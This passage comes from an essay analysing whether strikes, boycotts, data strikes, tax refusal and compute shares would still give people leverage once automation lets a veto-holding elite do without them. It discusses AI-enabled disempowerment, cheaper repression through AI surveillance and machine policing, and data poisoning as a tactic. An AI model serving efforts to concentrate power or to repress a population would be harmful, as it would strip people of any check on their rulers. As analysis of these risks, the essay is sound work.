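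The pressure passed from shoppers to shopkeepers and from shopkeepers to the government, much as in Galtung's chain. Black South Africans could hurt shopkeepers because they had money to spend, which they earned largely because white employers needed their labor.

### A day's shopping and a million cars

Recent boycotts have left much better data. On Friday, 24 January 2025, Croatians stayed out of shops to protest against high prices. Badovinac (2025), reporting for the public broadcaster, cited tax records showing that retailers took 28.6 million euros that day, down 53% from 60.5 million the Friday before. The prime minister called the boycott an important message and promised to consider it when the government set new price caps the following week. The government was already preparing those caps, so it is hard to say what difference the boycott made.

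A one-day boycott, like a one-day strike, is mostly a demonstration, and the shops probably lost little. The missing 31.9 million euros was about 1% of what all Croatian businesses took in that month. Their total takings in January were 10% higher than a year earlier, while prices rose only 4%, according to Lider's *Croats Spent More at the Beginning of the Year Despite Boycotts* (2025). In early February, after the organizers had extended the boycott to more products and businesses, the number of receipts fell by 7% but the amount spent hardly changed. Many people presumably bought the same things on another day.

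Tesla lost far more, over a much longer period. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated how many American buyers the carmaker lost because of the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. They compared sales in counties with more and fewer Democratic voters before and after October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter. Tesla had already been gaining ground in Democratic counties, which would have skewed a simple comparison, so they used one method that allowed for the earlier trend and another that compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars.

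Both methods gave similar results. By April 2025, Tesla had lost 1 million to 1.26 million sales, equal to 67% to 83% of the number it actually sold. The study measures a mostly unorganized partisan backlash, but it shows how much business a company can lose when customers turn against its owner.

Almost all the lost buyers bought another electric or hybrid car instead, which made the choice easy for them and limited the damage to one company. If the same owners had controlled every carmaker, buyers would have had to go without a new car to have any effect.

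An owner as rich as Musk can afford to lose a lot of money for something he wants more. He continued his political activity for more than two years while the losses grew. In April 2025, after Tesla reported a steep fall in profit, he said he would spend less time working for the Trump administration, but his temporary appointment was about to reach its legal limit anyway.

Governments sometimes treat a call for a boycott as a threat. In April 2025, Turkish police detained 11 people suspected of urging a one-day shopping boycott over the jailing of Istanbul's mayor (Ali, 2025, *Turkey detains 11 people over shopping boycott*). As evidence that the boycott had failed, the trade minister said card payments had risen from 14 billion liras the day before to 28 billion on the day itself (Bianet, *Government says shopping boycott had no impact*), but the day before was a public holiday. He also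 said spending was above its recent daily average, which is a fairer comparison, though people may well shop more after a holiday.

### Does an automated producer need customers?

Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, liked to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford plant in the 1950s. A manager asked him how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the manager would get them to buy Fords. His point was that companies need wage earners to buy their products.

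This is true of a company that depends on sales to the public, but it need not be true of a whole economy. Suppose the council in the invented country owns all the machines, which still make 1,000 units a year. It pays the population enough money to buy 300 units, and people spend it in the council's shops. The council uses the other 700 units for new machines, guards and its own projects.

If everyone stops buying, the council's shops take no money, but the council still has the 300 units of goods and can put the machines to other work. If it also stops the payments, it gains 300 units a year, because people are refusing goods it was in effect giving away.

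A boycott would hurt the council only if people got their money from a source it didn't control and that money could buy something the council wanted. For example, people might rent land they own to foreign companies and be paid in foreign currency that the council needs. A boycott could also work indirectly if independent shopkeepers depended on the boycotters for their income and the council needed the shopkeepers, as in South Africa.

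Automated industries could also sell to one another instead of to households. In a growth model that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937, industries use one another's products and reinvest everything left over. Workers' food is only an input to production, like coal, so it drops out if there are no workers. If 100 machines can build ten more in a year, their owner has 110 after one year and 121 after two, without selling anything to a household.

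The model shows that such an economy is possible, but not that any owner would want it. Today, by contrast, household spending makes up about two-thirds of American GDP, and a lasting boycott of most of what companies sell would ruin many of them before they could convert their factories to other uses.

Relatively few households pay AI companies directly. In April 2026, only 2.9% of American consumers in a large set of card data paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The same study found that the largest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Anthropic, by contrast, has 11,900 customers that each spend more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But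 many of these business customers sell to households, so AI companies still depend on the public indirectly.

People have already tried refusing an AI service. After OpenAI accepted a contract with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295%. OpenAI kept the contract but made a real concession. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and said the contract would be amended to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*).

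Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, which suggests that many of those users switched to a competitor (Fortune, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). In June, ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users, although its market share had fallen below 50% (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

Giving up every AI service would be much harder than changing provider. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, some users protested because they had built their work around it, and others because they thought of it as a companion. Their demand for continued access suggests how hard they would find it to give up AI services altogether. Even if they did, a veto holder who needs neither their money nor their data could let them leave.

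### Data strikes

People also supply AI companies with data when they write, search, click and correct mistakes. *Data Leverage* (Vincent et al., 2020) examines how the public could use this data to influence technology companies. In a data strike, people stop using a service, use privacy tools or demand that a company delete their data. They can also poison data by supplying misleading information, or give their data to a competitor.

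A data strike differs from a strike at work because the company keeps what it has already learned. Vincent and colleagues point out that deleting old data has little effect unless the law also makes companies delete or retrain the models they built with it. They also suggest that organizers study learning curves, which show how much a model improves with more data.

Each addition of training data usually improves a model less than the one before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of training data. By that formula, a strike withholding half the data would raise the error by only about 7%, and one withholding 90% would raise it by about 26%. A small group, such as doctors who recorded a rare disease, could do more damage if nobody else could supply its information.

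Since 2020, data owners have become more willing to withhold their data from AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that in a single year websites put about 5% of the text in one major training collection off limits to these companies, and more than 28% of the text from the collection's most actively maintained sources.

But developers have learned to do without some of this data by training models on synthetic data generated by computers. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate if each one learns only from the output of the one before. This would give people lasting leverage if developers had to keep replacing human data with synthetic data, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the deterioration stops if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. A developer that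 already has a copy of the internet therefore has less to fear from a data strike than one that is just starting.

In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can often check an answer, so a model can practise on problems without human examples. It can't learn this way what people currently want or whom they plan to vote for. A data strike would therefore hurt a veto holder who needed new information about people and couldn't get it by watching them. If he wanted the information only to please customers he no longer needed, he could do without it.

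### Taxes, rent and land

Refusing to pay taxes is effective against a government that depends on its taxpayers for revenue. Millions of people in Britain refused to pay the poll tax, a flat charge on almost every adult that began in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Local councils still had to fund schools and rubbish collection while pursuing each non-payer through the courts. The government replaced the tax in 1993, though riots and a revolt in its own party had also made the tax a political liability.

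A veto holder who owned the machines could take what he needed directly from their output. If people lived on payments from him, he could deduct any tax before they received the money, so they could not refuse to pay it.

The success of a rent strike depends on what it costs to evict the tenants. A landlord loses income if his tenants stop paying, but he can normally replace them. Tenants do best when there are too many of them to evict or when nobody else would move in. Machines could make evictions cheap, and an owner who didn't need the rent might prefer an empty building.

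Land is more promising because someone may want it even if he has no use for the people on it. In 1971, the French government announced that it would enlarge an army camp on the Larzac plateau. The army needed the local farmers' fields but not their labor, and 103 farmers pledged not to leave. They and their supporters obstructed the plan for ten years, until François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 and cancelled it. Holding out until an election would not have helped them against a veto holder nobody could vote out.

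People could also occupy a place that an automated economy needs, such as a port or the approach to a power station. This works only if the veto holder needs the place and cannot or will not remove the people in it. If machines can carry them away, the occupation is protected only by his reluctance to harm them or by somebody else's reaction.

### What remains of the six sources

Full automation would affect each of Sharp's six sources of power differently.

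| Source | What full automation removes | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The need for workers and police to accept the ruler's right to command | Recognition by fellow rulers and foreign governments, and by anyone whose respect he wants |
| Human resources | The need for large numbers of people to obey | Companionship, and the support of anyone who shares control of the machines |
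| Skills and knowledge | The need for engineers, administrators and other experts | Honest information about what people think and want |
| Intangible factors | The need for habits of obedience to keep people at work | Habits that stop people from obstructing machines, and loyalty within the ruling group |
| Material resources | The need for human labor in farms, mines and factories, and for taxes on wages | Land, minerals and equipment that other people own |
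| Sanctions | The need for police, soldiers and guards | The choices of anyone who can change the machines' instructions |

Of a ruler's sources of power, authority is the one people could most easily keep withholding, because they can stop believing in his right to rule whatever his machines do. Sharp thought that a ruler's power begins to disintegrate when he loses this authority. He was thinking mainly of people who would stop working and obeying, but he also argued that punishment alone can't hold a ruling group together, and that its members need some other reason to accept one another's authority.

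Public opinion could still influence the council after full automation, even without anyone stopping work. Suppose the council has five members and the machines follow any instruction that three of them approve, so each member needs the support of at least two others. If three members became ashamed of the charter, or their children refused to speak to them until it changed, they could change it.

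The philosopher David Hume had made a related argument in 1741, that governments must rest on opinion because the governed are always stronger than those who govern them. A sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he still had to lead his own guards by their opinions. This argument depends on the guards being human, because an emperor guarded by machines could rule everyone by force.

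Park and Tegmark similarly argue in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) that workers who became economically useless would eventually lose their bargaining power over social and political questions as well as economic ones. In Sharp's own theory, the effect of disobedience is proportional to how much the ruler depends on the people who disobey, so even universal disobedience would achieve nothing against a ruler who doesn't depend on them at all.

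Refusing to recognize a ruler's authority would probably still limit rulers who share power or need recognition abroad. It would limit one person with sole control of the machines only as much as he cared what others thought. He might care a great deal, since people want respect even when they have everything else. But the population could not count on this, and he could surround himself with admirers.

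A ruler's family and associates would have more influence over him than a crowd of strangers, but he might find substitutes for them too. In 1992, Susana Higuchi, the wife of Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, publicly accused his relatives of corruption. He later took away her title of first lady, gave the role to their daughter Keiko, and stayed in power until 2000. People close to a ruler would threaten him more by refusing if they also held something he couldn't replace, such as a vote on the council or a password to the machines.

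### Food, money and time

Even a refusal that hurts a veto holder has to last long enough to make him give in. Suppose the council in the invented country owns the machines and values the present charter at 50 units. In the earlier example, when machines replaced labor poorly and labor's share was 50%, a total strike cost the owners about 10 units a week, so the strikers would have to be able to hold out for more than five weeks. When machines replaced labor well and labor's share was 10%, the strike cost the owners less than 2 units a week, so the strikers would need about 29 weeks. If the strike cost the council nothing, the council would not give in however long the strike lasted.

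Unions save money to support their members during strikes. In 2023, the United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its strike fund and paid strikers $500 a week. If all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three big Detroit carmakers had struck together, the money would have lasted about 11 weeks. The union called out only a few plants at first, which made the fund last longer and left the companies unsure which plants would strike next.

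The South African boycotters had an advantage over strikers because they could keep earning wages while they refused to shop. But they still needed food, so they depended on black traders in the townships. The police understood this and detained five black businessmen near Johannesburg and closed their shops. In Daveyton, they stopped delivery trucks from reaching the township's stores. Employers could also retaliate. During one boycott in East London, a port city in the Eastern Cape, they sacked black staff, according to *Consumer boycotts*, an account from the time. The organizers of the next boycott warned that they would intensify it if this happened again.

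Governments can also pressure strikers by cutting welfare payments. During the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the state deducted about £15 a week from benefits for strikers' families, assuming the union was giving them strike pay, which it was not. Local support groups ran kitchens and handed out food parcels, and many miners stayed out for almost a year. But the government had stockpiled coal, and the miners went back without an agreement.

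These strikers and boycotters could get help from people whose income their opponent didn't control. British miners received money from other unions, and Kosovo Albanians paid for their schools partly with contributions from relatives abroad. If a whole population lives on payments from the veto holder, nobody at home has a separate income to share. In the invented country, the council would save almost 6 units a week by cutting off everyone's payments. The council could also cut off only the organizers, which would frighten the rest without starving them.

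People might save part of their payments for a strike, but the savings would help only if they could spend them. The veto holder could freeze their accounts or refuse to sell them the food his machines produce. Stored food and medicine would be safer, as would farms, water supplies and power stations that people could run themselves.

People who still earn wages could support those who have already lost their jobs. Park and Tegmark argue that they often don't, because they underestimate how soon automation will reach them. They model the conflict as a series of battles between a movement to restrict AI and an opposing side made up mainly of AI companies. Each side divides its strength among separate groups, and winning a battle moves the fight into the other side's territory. If the opposing side is twice as strong overall but split into ten groups, a united movement wins the conflict about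 80% of the time. A movement split into five groups wins 33% of the time, and one split into ten wins 0.1%. In the model, even a united movement's chances fall towards zero as its opponent gets stronger.

People who could feed themselves could hold out indefinitely, but this alone would put no pressure on the veto holder. The Kosovo Albanians ran their own schools and clinics for years while Milošević ignored them. Self-sufficiency would threaten a veto holder mainly if he had been using the payments to control people, because he would need another way to make them obey.

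## Can leverage that is fading be turned into lasting power?

People who can still hurt a ruler by refusing to work, but expect to lose that ability, have good reason to demand something that will outlast it. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, mainly to explain why rich elites gave poor people the vote.

### Why ask for votes instead of money?

In the nineteenth century, the elites of several European countries extended voting rights to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to avoid revolution, and that offering money alone would not have been enough because nobody could trust the payments to continue.

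In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most years the poor can't organize a revolt, so the elite gives them nothing. Occasionally they can, and the elite would lose everything in a revolution. The elite can then either share its income while the danger lasts or extend the vote, which lets the majority set taxes from then on.

Suppose a poor person earns 10 units a year, the highest workable tax on the rich would add 6, and a revolution would permanently leave him with 14 a year. Democracy would give him 16 every year. An elite that shares only under threat would give him 16 in dangerous years and 10 in quiet ones. If he values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, and q is the chance that any future year is dangerous, the elite's offer is worth an average of 16 − 5.4(1 − q) a year.

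When q is 10%, the offer is worth about 11, less than the 14 from a revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote. When q is 80%, the offer is worth almost 15, so the poor accept the money. A population that can often threaten the elite may get less power than one that rarely can, because the first can enforce a promise by threatening again. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state decades before full democracy.

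Workers who expect machines to replace them are close to the opposite extreme. If they will never be able to threaten the elite again, q is zero and the elite's offer is worth only 10.6. By this reasoning, they should refuse the money and demand a change in who makes the rules.

But the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. If the elite could cancel it in the next quiet year, the vote would be worth no more than one year of payments. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Automation weakens this defence, because people have protected their votes partly with the same strikes and crowds that helped win them. Votes were never perfectly safe, even before automation. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America aimed specifically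 to reduce redistribution.

The council in the invented country has a trust problem too. It might trade its veto for a guaranteed income, but a population that could change any rule could later cancel that income. Harmful institutions often persist because of commitment problems, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared.

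The British record fits the model fairly well. When Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced the reform bill of 1831, he said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when the danger seemed to have passed, Parliament showed little interest in further reform. After an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed an act that expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

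The exact threshold for q is less certain than the general argument. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the original paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) explains that the correction concerned the proposition containing the threshold.

### When would the council give in?

Suppose conceding would cost the council 150 units over a year. If 90% of workers stayed out for that year, the strike formula used earlier gives a loss of 567 units when labor's share of income is 50%, and 132 when automation has cut it to 10%. If the council bears the whole loss, it concedes in the first case and refuses in the second. The country in the second case is still only partly automated, and under full automation the strike would cause no loss.

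The result depends heavily on how long the strike lasts and who pays for it.

| Walkout by 90% of workers | Council's loss before automation | Council's loss after partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| One year, council bears the whole loss | 567: concedes | 132: refuses |
| Eight weeks, council bears the whole loss | 87: refuses | 20: refuses |
| One year, council saves the strikers' wages | 117: refuses | 42: refuses |

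Before automation, the strikers would need to hold out for about 14 weeks before conceding became cheaper for the council than refusing, and after partial automation, about 59 weeks. In the last row's scenario, the council pays everyone's wages, and those who stay at work get their usual pay. The council would then refuse even before automation, so workers can't assume they have enough leverage today.

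A permanent concession is harder to win. If it costs the council 150 a year, and the council values each year at 90% of the one before, the total cost is 1,500. A workforce that could strike for three years in a row would cost the council about 1,537, so the council should concede. If the council expects machines to replace the workers after two years, it would lose only 1,077 by waiting, so it should refuse.

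Now suppose the council secretly plans to repeal the concession once the machines arrive in three years. It then loses only about 407 by conceding, less than it would lose in a single year's strike, so it should agree at once. A veto holder who gives way surprisingly easily may expect to take the concession back.

The council could also force people back to work. If it would lose 200 units by doing so, it loses less by conceding. If surveillance and machine policing reduce that loss to 50, the council should choose repression even when it would lose 567 to a strike.

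Growth could make some concessions easier to win. If output rises from 1,000 units to 5,000, a payment of 150 falls from 15% of output to 3%, and the council might make it out of mild sympathy or just to avoid trouble. But the veto may become more valuable as the economy grows, because people who could change the charter could claim a share of everything. If the loss from giving up the veto stays at 15% of output, it rises from 150 units to 750.

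### Would elites still need to share power?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that democracy may belong to a period between industrialization and widespread automation. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate, but more to fear from strikes and urban crowds. Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes would lose their force, and people without jobs might demand much more redistribution. He thought democracy would probably recede over the next several centuries, though he had little confidence in any theory of why it had spread.

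Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, since people can threaten their rulers with strikes and crowds even if few of them own guns. He gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers and taxes in wartime and for educated workers in industry. Machines could replace both the soldiers and the workers, so his forecast doesn't depend on Acemoglu and Robinson being right.

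Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich democracies. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with income above $10,000 per person in 1996 dollars. Rich people may mind taxes less when they have plenty left over, and elections push governments to help people whom new technology harms. He worries more about poor countries, and about authoritarian ones, where rulers don't face this pressure from voters.

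The income record is encouraging, but it is hard to extend to full automation because all those rich democracies needed workers. Elections also can't fix a problem if someone with a veto can block the fix. Boix himself warns that the owners of AI could use their money to drown out the majority.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) makes the most detailed pessimistic argument. It models a state that acts for the owners of capital and can respond to a threatened revolt by limiting automation, sharing income or using repression. As automation reduces wages, workers have less to lose by revolting and more to gain by seizing the machines, so the state has to share more income to prevent a revolt. The cost of repression, by contrast, remains a fixed share of output.

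Their formulas can be used to compare repression with income sharing in a country that produces 1,000 units of output, all of which goes to the owners. If repression costs 60% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt, the owners have a 95% chance of keeping 400 units, for an expected 380. If they share income instead, the best tax rate for them is 50%, so they keep 500 units if they survive. The table assumes that workers value public services at three times their cost, which favours sharing.

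| Threat of revolt | Owners' chance of surviving if they share | Expected income from sharing | Expected income from repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 300 | 380 |
| Weak | 94% | 469 | 380 |

The owners repress a dangerous population and share with a less threatening one. But if AI halves the cost of repression to 30% of output, repression yields 665 and is better for them than sharing in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI surveillance as a likely reason the cost would fall.

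They apply the same reasoning to democracies. If repression costs 60% of output, the owners in this example would support a coup once voters could tax them at more than 62%. If it costs 30%, the limit falls to about 34%. The choice between sharing and repression stays the same when the model includes new kinds of work for people.

This theory has not been tested empirically, and it assumes that the owners can act together. It is also about revolt rather than strikes, because the potential rebels are too small a part of the workforce for their absence to matter. Governments have responded in both ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating workers. Still, the model gives a good reason to doubt that a richer elite will automatically be more generous.

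### Income is easier to give than power

A universal basic income would protect people from poverty if their work lost its value. But it wouldn't by itself let them change an entrenched rule, because the council could pay everyone generously and still keep its veto.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the following year. Alaskans can at least vote for a different governor, while people living under the council would have no way to vote it out.

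Boix prefers a "universal basic capital", a grant of capital to each person at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend only the returns, and only as adults. But people who can't move or withdraw their capital have little more leverage than people on a basic income.

American law already includes a small version of this. A 2025 act provides $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track American shares. The sum is far too small to live on. The children will own a claim on companies' profits, but the fund managers vote the shares, and the children won't be able to stop the companies' machines.

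Giving people assets can even delay political reform. South Korea redistributed half its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter after the Second World War, when their governments feared communism. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality reduced unrest and helped both governments put off democracy for decades. The reforms left the farmers much better off, but a generous settlement may weaken a movement to remove a veto before it succeeds.

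### Bargaining over the machines

Unions can use a strike to influence whether and how employers automate. Dockworkers at American East and Gulf Coast ports went on strike in October 2024 and left automation for later talks. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce some semi-automated cranes, but have to add workers when they do.

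This is the clearest recent case of workers using a strike to gain some control over their replacement. But the contract expires in September 2030, and the dockworkers will need leverage again to renew it. An employer who develops better machines elsewhere before then could be in a much stronger position.

West Coast dockworkers made a different bargain in 1960, letting employers bring in machinery in return for a fund of $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The workforce shrank, but the remaining workers handled far more cargo. The new machines still needed operators, so the workers kept some leverage and could still close the ports. A similar deal would be much riskier if the next machines could run without operators.

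A contract also covers only the people who signed it. To have lasting influence over a whole economy, workers would need a law or constitutional rule giving them a say over automation everywhere. The council could block such a rule, so workers would have to win it while a strike could still force the council to agree.

### Keeping human refusal effective

Vogt and Subasinghe, the lawyers mentioned earlier, want the international principle against replacing strikers to cover AI. One union has already won something close to this. In 2025, after a strike of almost a year, American video game performers ratified a contract that lets them suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use digital copies of them to generate new material. The contract does less to stop companies from replacing strikers with a synthetic voice that copies nobody in particular.

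Canada has gone further by law. Since June 2025, it has broadly banned employers in federally regulated industries, such as airlines, railways and banks, from using replacement workers during strikes. But the ban is aimed mainly at human replacements. It restricts whose services an employer may use, so it doesn't clearly cover software.

Two months after the ban on strikebreakers took effect, more than 10,000 Air Canada flight attendants went on strike. The government ordered them back to work within a day, using a different power in the same labor code. They refused, and the airline reached a deal with their union three days after the strike began. The ban helped keep strikebreakers off the planes, but the flight attendants won because the airline couldn't fly without them. A law against AI strikebreakers would be weaker if planes could fly without a crew and the government allowed it.

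Staffing rules, supported mainly by unions, are meant to prevent that situation by requiring employers to keep people in certain jobs. A 2025 Illinois law requires a qualified human to teach each community college course. In California, truck drivers' unions backed bills to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

Rules that require a human worker preserve jobs more reliably than they preserve leverage. If a truck can drive itself, a driver's strike stops it only while someone enforces the law requiring him to be on board. The veto holder could suspend that law on the first day of a strike. The driver would keep his leverage only if the truck could not move without him and the owner could not quickly change that.

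Limits on automated policing would help preserve enforcers' power to refuse orders. In the earlier example of the crowd in the square, once machines did half the police jobs, four-fifths of the remaining officers would have had to refuse for their refusal to work. A useful limit would therefore have to be well below the point at which machines could act alone. It would also have to cover soldiers and private guards, or the council could send them instead.

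The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would cover policing, but existing law does much less. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing terrorist attacks. It also bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It doesn't require that arrests be made by humans, and it exempts national security.

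The European rules have some protection against repeal. An amendment needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of member governments. These are the veto players that Tsebelis described, and here they protect a limit on state power. A new government could repeal an ordinary national law after one election. But neither kind of law can stop a ruler who ignores it and has machines that obey him, so a limit on automated policing has to take effect before he has them.

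### Shares in compute

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips a country has and the quality of the systems running on them. If they are right, shares in compute that citizens could withhold might give them leverage over the machines that took their jobs, replacing the leverage they had as workers.

Suppose citizens of the invented country control 40% of its compute through equal shares, and each chip assigned to a citizen stops unless he keeps renewing his permission. If 90% of citizens withhold their shares, 36% of the country's compute goes idle. If output falls in proportion, the council loses 360 of its 1,000 units a year, even though nobody has a job to leave. Since the council would lose only 150 by conceding, it should give in.

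The loss would be smaller if the council could move the remaining compute to its most important uses. Citizens would also lose any rent from their shares, so they would need savings, as strikers do. Poor people might have to lease their shares on long contracts, and if the council was the tenant, it could buy their leverage cheaply.

The permission would have to be enforced physically as well as legally. If a share is only an entry in a government register, the council can cancel it and keep using the chips. Locks built into the hardware would be harder to remove, especially if the chips came from abroad and the manufacturer refused to help. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a simpler feature, adding geolocation to chips to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states. A lock controlled by millions of citizens would be much harder to implement, and whoever ran the permission system could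 gain a veto.

New chips would also have to come under the same rule. If the council tripled the country's compute to 3,000 units with chips it alone controlled, a withdrawal by 90% of citizens would still take only 360 units from it. If the value of its veto had also tripled, to 450, it would refuse.

No country appears to have adopted anything like this. It would be hard to build and easy to weaken, but it is the only one of these proposals that could preserve mass leverage without making anyone do unnecessary work. The best time to build it would be before machines can make and install chips without people, while engineers and electricians can still refuse to install chips that lack the locks.

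### Who would use the power, and for what?

Lasting blocking power can protect an injustice as easily as a right. The Ulster strikers of 1974 used their control of electricity to bring down a power-sharing government. The 1922 revolt of white miners on South Africa's goldfields is an even closer precedent. Mine owners wanted to give some of the white miners' jobs to black workers, whom they paid much less. The white miners struck to keep the colour bar. The government crushed the revolt with troops, artillery and aircraft, and about 200 people died.

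The miners lost the strike, but in 1924 white voters elected a coalition that included the Labour Party. In 1926 the coalition passed a law that reserved skilled mining jobs for white and mixed-race workers. Workers who feared replacement had secured their position in law at the expense of people who could not vote, and the restrictions lasted for decades.

Equal shares in compute would be fairer than leverage held by people who happen to work at a chokepoint. But a majority could still use their shares against a minority, for example by withholding compute until the government repealed a civil rights law. Requiring more people to take part before a withdrawal could begin would prevent small groups from disrupting the country, but it would also make withdrawals harder to use against the council.

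Giving the population a formal veto would not help it change the old charter. In Tsebelis's terms, another veto player can only shrink the set of possible changes, so the charter would stay in place if the council and the population could each block reform. The population needs a way to change the charter without the council's consent, or enough leverage to make the council consent.

Striking early could also push an employer to automate, destroying the leverage the strike was meant to demonstrate. Suppose that replacing a group of technicians would cost their employer 200 units and save him 120 in wages, so he keeps them. If a warning strike leads him to expect a later one that would cost him 100, replacing the technicians would save him 220, so he buys the machines.

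The risk of revolt can also slow automation. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, individual firms ignore this risk when they automate, but a state that can neither share income nor repress people holds automation below the level that would maximize output. They cite Elizabeth I, who refused to support a knitting machine because she thought it would ruin her poor subjects. In the model, a state that can repress people instead pushes automation beyond the level that would maximize output, because the owners gain from reducing labor's share.

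An early strike is therefore most promising where a replacement is still years away and repression is expensive. Its demands should include control over the replacement, because a pay rise alone gives the employer another reason to automate. If workers waited for certainty about the technology, they would know what they were bargaining over, but by then the employer might be able to run the machines without them.
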